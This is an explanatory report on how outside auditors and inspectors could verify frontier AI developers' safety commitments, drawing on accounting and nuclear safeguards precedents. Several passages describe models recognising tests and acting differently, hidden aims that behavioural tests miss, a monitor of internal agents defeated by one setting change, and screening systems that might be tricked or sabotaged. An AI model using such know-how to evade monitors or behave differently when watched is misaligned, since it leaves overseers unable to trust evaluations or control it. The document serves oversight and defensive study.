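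Waiting for a complete standard would be a mistake, since auditors will learn what works partly by doing audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the goals of audits fixed and letting the methods change as AI does. They also want to know how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Testing this would be a good early experiment, because if two competent teams gave the same developer opposite verdicts, a regulator shouldn't base a fine on one of them.

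### Vague promises, and promises that companies weaken

Some frameworks are so loosely worded that a company could hardly break them. Homewood and colleagues note that OpenAI described its risk thresholds as "speculative" in the first version of its framework, and that Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that it "may" consult outside experts before final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. An auditor could not find Anthropic in breach of that provision, whether or not it consulted anyone.

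A review can still be useful if the auditor has a third option besides pass and fail, which is to report that a promise is too vague to test and suggest testable wording. For example, the company could replace "may consult experts" with a promise to consult two experts whenever a model's test score comes within 10% of a threshold. Publishing a list of untestable promises would embarrass a company more than quietly passing it would, but it wouldn't force the company to write better ones.

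A company that expects an audit also has a reason to weaken its promises. There is no good evidence on how often this happens to AI frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened theirs, but they cited competition from less careful developers, not audits.

Compliance reviews are especially open to this problem because the company writes the standard. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose are less vulnerable, because the auditor also compares the company with the law and with good practice elsewhere. A company that deleted a test all its rivals ran would still have to explain why. Auditors could also judge each decision against the framework in force at the time and list every change since the last audit. The company could still lower its standards, but it couldn't use the weaker version to excuse an earlier breach.

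### Auditors who serve their clients

In Gujarat, auditors reported far more honestly when the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them. Brundage and colleagues hoped for progress towards other ways of paying AI auditors by the end of 2026. In the meantime, they want audit firms to avoid relying on one client for much of their income. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's fees coming from one client. AI audit firms would find it hard to stay below that in a market with so few clients.

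Another remedy is to inspect the auditors. After the accounting scandal at Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit publicly traded companies. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the board's record is some evidence of how well inspection works under that arrangement.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom were in countries that didn't let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspect them. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that auditors reported problems with clients' controls more often after inspectors had criticised more of their work.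 Shroff (2020) found that foreign companies raised more outside money and invested more after the board published inspection reports on their auditors, which suggests that investors trusted the accounts more.

These results are encouraging, but they don't directly measure accounting errors or fraud. An auditor who fears an inspector may also issue some unnecessary warnings. Still, the findings are mostly consistent, and they suggest that auditors paid by their clients become stricter when someone else may check their work.

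Inspections also need protection from leaks. KPMG hired people from the oversight board, and some of them obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then went back over the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors saw it. The inspections were supposed to show how KPMG normally worked, but the leak let the firm improve the sample first.

An inspector of AI auditors would face the same danger, because the field is small and people move easily between developers, evaluation groups and government. Waiting periods between jobs would help, and so would selecting the audits to be inspected at random, shortly before each inspection. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's credentials. One way to test an auditor's work would be to give a second team the same access and see whether it reaches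 the same conclusion.

### How much a clean report should reassure

A clean audit report can make people less careful, as it may have done for KiK before the Ali Enterprises fire. The public also often takes a financial audit as a guarantee against fraud, which auditors don't claim to provide.

A clean audit report is more reassuring if the audit was likely to find any problem. In an invented example, 20 of 100 developers have seriously broken their frameworks, and auditors never accuse an innocent one. If audits find 40% of serious breaches, they catch eight of the 20, and the other 12 get clean reports along with the 80 that complied. So 12 of the 92 developers with clean reports, or 13%, are in serious breach. If audits find 90% of serious breaches, only two of the 82 developers with clean reports, or about 2%, are in serious breach.

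The weaker audit therefore lowers the risk only from 20% to 13%. A customer who treats its clean report as proof of safety and drops other precautions could easily end up worse off than with no audit.

Brundage and colleagues answer that every report should state its assurance level, what the auditor examined and what the company withheld. This helps people who read the report, but a company can still advertise that it "passed an independent audit" without mentioning that the audit took three weeks and covered one model. An oversight board could require companies to give the level and scope whenever they mention the result. It could also publish a list of current audits so that customers could see when a certificate had lapsed.

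## What an inspector could verify about a developer's safety commitments

How much a clean report should reassure people also depends on which promise the inspector checked. An inspector can often confirm that a developer ran a particular test on a particular day, but it is much harder to confirm that the developer's records include every model it has.

Nuclear inspectors call these two tasks verifying correctness and verifying completeness. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't secretly making them. Each country declares what nuclear material it has and where, and the IAEA says its job is to verify that the declaration is correct, meaning everything listed is as described, and complete, meaning nothing is missing.

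### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Until the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors mostly visited declared sites, measured the material there and compared it with the accounts. Richard Hooper, who managed the later reforms, writes in a 2003 article for the agency that this system was reliable for declared material but had limited ability to find anything else. The agency already had the right to look further, but in practice it assumed that each country's first report was complete.

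In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency had been checking the fuel for two Iraqi reactors, but those checks revealed little about what Iraq was doing elsewhere. According to the IAEA, its inspectors had to rely partly on information from other governments when they searched for the rest of the programme.

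In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers in countries that accept it. These countries must report all their nuclear activities, from uranium mines to waste, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice and collect environmental samples away from declared locations. Analysts compare the results with satellite images, technical journals and information from other governments, and assess the country as a whole instead of one site at a time.

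What the agency can conclude about a country depends on its powers there. For 2006, it concluded only that declared material had remained in peaceful use in 78 countries without the protocol, according to its statement on the Acronym Institute's website. Where a country fully applies the protocol, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material there is in peaceful use. It had reached that conclusion for 72 countries by the end of 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*.

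Inspectors with wider powers still need the cooperation of those they inspect. Hooper contrasts South Africa, which helped inspectors through a long and eventually successful review of its first declaration, with North Korea, which cooperated less and less as problems emerged. In 2003 the agency still couldn't say whether North Korea's declaration was complete.

Inspectors of AI developers should word their conclusions just as carefully. "The tests we examined were genuine" is a much weaker claim than "the company reported every test". Completeness is harder to check for AI in one respect, because someone can copy a model file in secret, while nuclear work can leave physical traces. But training a large model needs a lot of computing hardware, which is difficult to hide.

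### Did the company run the required tests?

The commitment to test a model before release is the easiest of the six to check. Suppose a framework requires a test for biological weapons capabilities before every release. The inspector needs the test log, the release approval and the model's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its weights that changes if anyone alters them. If the fingerprint in the log matches the released model's and the test came before the release, the company ran the required test on the model it released.

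The inspector should read the test records in the company's own systems and compute the released model's fingerprint independently. Records of computing jobs provide another check, because a real test uses computing time. A company that fabricated a test afterwards would have to make several sets of records agree.

A company could mislead more easily by testing an earlier version and dismissing the later changes as minor, or by calling a release "experimental" so that the rule doesn't apply. An inspector can use the fingerprint to detect that an earlier version was tested. If the dispute is over what counts as "experimental", the inspector can report it but not always settle it. The evidence that a test took place can therefore be strong.

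An inspector can only partly verify that a test was good enough. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that a test result rests on several assumptions: that the developer has thought of the main ways its model could cause harm, that the test tasks resemble the dangerous ones, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. They argue that developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well, and that regulators should make them state and defend each one. An inspector could then check those defences.

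The Frontier Model Forum reports that repeating a test often uncovers mistakes in the original procedure, biased scoring or results that change with small differences in wording. But doing so can require a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules.

### Did it report all the results?

An inspector can easily compare published scores with the logs behind them. The harder question is whether the company left any scores out.

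Suppose a model's answers vary by chance, so that it exceeds a danger threshold in 80% of test runs. A single run would probably reveal the danger. But a company that runs the test ten times has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of getting at least one score below the threshold, and it could publish that score and call the other runs exploratory. Brundage and colleagues suggest that testers register their methods and success criteria in advance, which would make this harder.

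An inspector can check a large number of records by taking a random sample. If 2% of the records are false, the chance that all 100 records in a sample are genuine is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the inspector has an 87% chance of drawing at least one false record. A sample of 149 raises this to 95%.

The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every false record. If the inspector recognises only half of them, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 100 records falls to about 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

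Checking a random sample of records is likely to reveal falsification only if the company falsified a fair number of them, and it may need to change only one. If a company with 5,000 records changes the single score that would have delayed a release, a random sample of 100 has only a 2% chance of including it. The inspector should therefore also read every result near a threshold.

If the company never logged the bad results, an inspector can't find them in the log, even by reading every record. The inspector has to start from a different source, as METR did when it used the agents' message board to find missing transcripts at OpenAI. For example, the inspector could draw 100 jobs from the computing cluster's own records and ask what each one was for. If 2% of the jobs were unreported tests, the chance of drawing at least one would again be 87%. But a company could still run tests on machines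 that those records don't cover, so the inspector could at best partly confirm that it reported everything.

### Do the misuse safeguards work?

An inspector can test a model's safeguards against misuse directly instead of relying on the company's records. Skilled testers try to get dangerous help from the model, as a criminal would. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes five principles for such tests, along with a template of questions for developers to answer.

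The testers need the product exactly as customers use it. Testing a version without safeguards also helps, because it shows how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed.

A company could mislead the testers by applying stricter filters to their accounts, or by relaxing the filters after they leave. Testers can guard against this by also using ordinary customer accounts that the company can't trace to them, and by repeating some attacks later.

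One successful attack that others can repeat is strong evidence that the safeguards are inadequate, but a lack of successful attacks is weaker evidence that they are adequate. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, testers who make 1,000 independent attempts have about a 5% chance of seeing none succeed (0.997^1000), so a clean result can't rule out a weakness of that size. A criminal who also makes 1,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Criminals can also invent methods that the testers never thought of, so a favourable finding is only partial evidence that the safeguards work.

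### Does the company protect its model weights as promised?

What an inspector can verify depends on how specific the promise is. A company might promise that only 20 named employees can copy a model's weights, that each needs a second person's approval, and that the system records every attempt. An inspector can check all of this by comparing the permissions with the approvals and asking an employee who isn't on the list to try to make a copy.

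The inspector should ask for the history of the permissions as well as the current list, because a company could remove 50 people the day before the visit and restore them the day after. The company could also show the inspector a well-guarded main store while researchers keep copies on other servers. A search for large files and unusual transfers might find some of those copies, but only on machines the company reveals.

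An inspection shouldn't make theft easier. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks in outside evaluation, including stolen login details and access that continues after the work ends. Google supported the research, and developers have an interest in stressing these risks, but the risks are still a good reason for inspectors to work on the company's premises.

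An inspection can provide strong evidence that the named controls worked on the days the inspector examined them. It provides weaker evidence that they protect every copy, and very weak evidence that nobody has already stolen the weights. A clean log does little to rule out theft, because a skilled thief may delete the traces.

### Did a dangerous capability lead to a pause?

An inspector can check a promise to pause if both the trigger and the pause are specific. Suppose a framework says that training must stop once a model solves half of a certain set of hacking tasks. If the test log has a score of 54% on 3 March and the job records show training until 12 March, the company broke its promise.

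Many triggers are vaguer than this. If training must stop when a model gives "significant help" to an attacker, the company can accept the score of 54% and still argue that real attacks are harder than the test tasks. It could also postpone the test, or stop training the named model while continuing the same work under another project. The inspector would need emails, meeting notes and interviews to see whether managers believed their own argument.

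A pause in research is harder to confirm than a pause in training because researchers can develop ideas with little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having AI systems screen all code at high-risk organisations and report only findings relevant to compliance. Such screening might also cover experiment logs and research documents. But outside inspectors would have to verify that the right screening took place every time, and someone might trick the screening system, or the system might sabotage the check.

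In most cases, an inspector could only partly verify a developer's safety commitments. If no model has reached the threshold at which the developer committed to stop, there is no decision to examine, and the inspector can check only whether the developer has the people and procedures to stop.

### Did any training run or internal use escape the framework?

To verify this commitment, an inspector has to establish only that the developer has declared all the relevant work. For large training runs, the best method is compute accounting, which means tracking how the developer uses its computing power and looking for any use that the declared work doesn't explain.

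A hypothetical developer has 100,000 AI chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its records assign 69 million to declared jobs and 1.5 million to repairs and idle time, leaving 1.5 million unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the unexplained time is enough for about 2 × 10^24 operations. That is about 2% of the 10^26 operations at which California's law begins to cover a model, so the gap is too small to hide a run of that size. But it could easily be large enough to retrain an existing model to ignore its safeguards.

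The result also depends on the company labelling its computing jobs honestly, since it might record a secret training run as ordinary customer use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for the traffic. The proposal doesn't cover hardware that the company never declared, which leaves the problem that inspectors had in Iraq. Inspectors could look for hidden hardware by comparing the company's declaration with chip makers' sales records, electricity bills and contracts for rented computers.

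Internal use is harder to track because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. The company itself may not know about all of it. In March 2026 METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a single software setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, which was then much less likely to be monitored. METR thought an outsider unfamiliar with Anthropic's systems would have been unlikely to notice this flaw.

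With good records, an inspector could probably make a partial finding about very large training runs. A claim that the framework was applied to every internal use would be weak, even if everyone at the company was honest.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that nuclear inspectors don't face. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the models picked out the test roughly 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families they studied, the newest model did best.

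A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites 2025 research by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. That result may not hold for newer models. A model that does behave differently might behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters.

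*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who seemed to be asking. The models' behaviour differed little on average, but they were more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, while newer ones no longer did.

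Inspectors could also study real conversations, which a model is less likely to treat as a test. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that inspectors need to find a way to do this. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce objected that random samples of real use can't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, but an inspector could still use real conversations to check whether the model behaves as it did in the tests.

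### Tests can't prove that a danger is absent

Even if a model didn't recognise tests, a good result would be limited evidence of safety. A model that writes a working cyberattack clearly has that ability, but if it fails, the testers may have prompted it badly or given it the wrong tools. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that its evaluations can't provide confident assurance that a system is safe.

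Hidden aims are even harder to rule out. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model hiding an aim during tests can give the same answers as a model with no hidden aim. More tests of the same kind won't distinguish the two, so Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside the model as well.

An inspector could check a model for deception with a probe, a simple program that looks for patterns in the model's internal calculations. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare in practice, in which case most flagged answers could be honest. If 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive, such a probe flags up to 99 of them along with about 1,000 honest answers, so only about one flagged answer in 11 is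 deceptive. A probe is therefore useful for choosing which answers to read closely, but it can't prove that a model is honest. Seth and Sankarapu also accept that the study of models' internals isn't mature enough to settle these questions.

Any result also goes out of date when the developer changes or replaces the model, so Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as that part changes. Inspectors might review the company's decision-making once or twice a year, examine each training run and release as it happens, and automatically monitor how public products behave.

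### Judgements that no record can settle

Safety frameworks often require someone to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. An inspector can find out who decided, what evidence they had, whether anyone objected and whether the company treated similar cases the same way. None of this shows whether a 1% chance of a serious accident, for example, is acceptable, because that depends on how people value the benefits, who bears the risk and how much they trust the estimate.

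The reasoning is still worth checking. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a holistic review, outsiders follow the argument from the test results to the decision and look for weak steps and unstated assumptions. Suppose a developer argues that its model can't help build a biological weapon because the model failed a laboratory quiz. A reviewer could reasonably reply that the quiz didn't test whether the model can guide someone through an experiment. The reviewer would have found a fault in the argument without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

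### Tools that widen what inspectors can check

Secure on-site access is ready now. Other industries have used it for decades. The United States, for example, has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its staff work in a lockable room and can read the relevant systems but not change them. Charnock and colleagues want similar protections at AI developers.

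Working inside a company for months may also make inspectors less critical. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, said Amodei's plan to place evaluators alongside staff was a recipe for "cultural capture". Rotating some of the inspectors and having outsiders recheck the team's conclusions would help.

Outside evaluators often lack access to model internals, though it is technically possible, since developers' own researchers have it. Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only ask the model questions and read its answers. The middle level adds partial information about the model's calculations and the ability to retrain it, and the highest gives full access to weights and training data. The European Union's Code of Practice promises evaluators "sufficient access", but the term has no agreed definition. Apollo Research argued in May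 2026 that evaluators need deeper access because models recognise when they are being tested.

Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip, could let evaluators run private tests on a developer's private model without either side seeing the other's secrets. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. By January 2026 the method had worked only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

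Records of computing use are partly ready for inspection. A developer that shares chips among many teams needs some record of who uses them, but an inspector would also need to confirm that the record is complete and its labels are accurate. Brundage and colleagues consider this technically difficult and expect auditors to take the company's word for it in less thorough audits.

Hardware-based proofs are still mostly at the research stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a method in which a developer saves copies of its model throughout training and records which data it used. An inspector can then repeat a short stretch of training and check whether it leads from one saved copy to the next. Another proposal would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to record what the chips do. A prototype in *AIBoMGen* (2026) produces signed training records, but only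 for simple tasks with tables and images, far below the scale of a frontier model. These tools could make records much harder to fake, but they can't detect an undeclared data centre.

Protected staff interviews need no new technology. Chiodo told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents is no more useful than giving them none, and that they mainly need access to people. An employee can tell an inspector about missing records that a search of the existing ones could not reveal.

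Protecting employees from retaliation matters as much as interviewing them. Suppose 20 employees know about a hidden training run, and each has a 5% chance of telling an inspector. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 1%, that figure falls to 18%. Inspectors should therefore choose whom to interview and hold the interviews without a manager present. Brundage and colleagues also suggest rewarding employees who report undisclosed computing power.

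### The six commitments compared

The ratings below assume that inspectors can read live records and interview staff in private.

| Commitment | Best evidence | Access needed | How a company could mislead | Strength of a favourable finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run required tests before release | Test logs, model fingerprints, release approvals | Live records and the released model | Test another version; call the release experimental | Strong that the tests took place; partial that they were good enough |
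| Report results fully | Test logs compared with computing jobs; plans registered in advance | All test records and an independent list of jobs | Publish the best of several runs; leave bad runs out of the log | Strong for the published scores; partial for completeness |
| Keep misuse safeguards working | Repeated attacks by skilled testers | The public product, plus a version without safeguards | Apply stricter filters to testers; relax them later | Partial, though a successful attack is strong evidence of failure |
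| Protect model weights to a stated standard | Permissions and their history, transfer logs, attempted copying | Security systems, on site | Hide extra copies; change permissions for the visit | Strong for named controls; partial for all copies; weak that no theft has occurred |
| Pause after finding a dangerous capability | Dated test scores, training jobs, decision records | Computing records, internal messages, staff | Delay the test; dispute the result; rename the project | Strong for a numerical trigger and a named training run; otherwise partial or weak |
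| Keep every large training run and internal use within the framework | Computing totals, hardware purchases, electricity use, interviews | All data centres, suppliers' records, staff | Mislabel jobs; use undeclared hardware | Partial for very large runs; weak for internal use |
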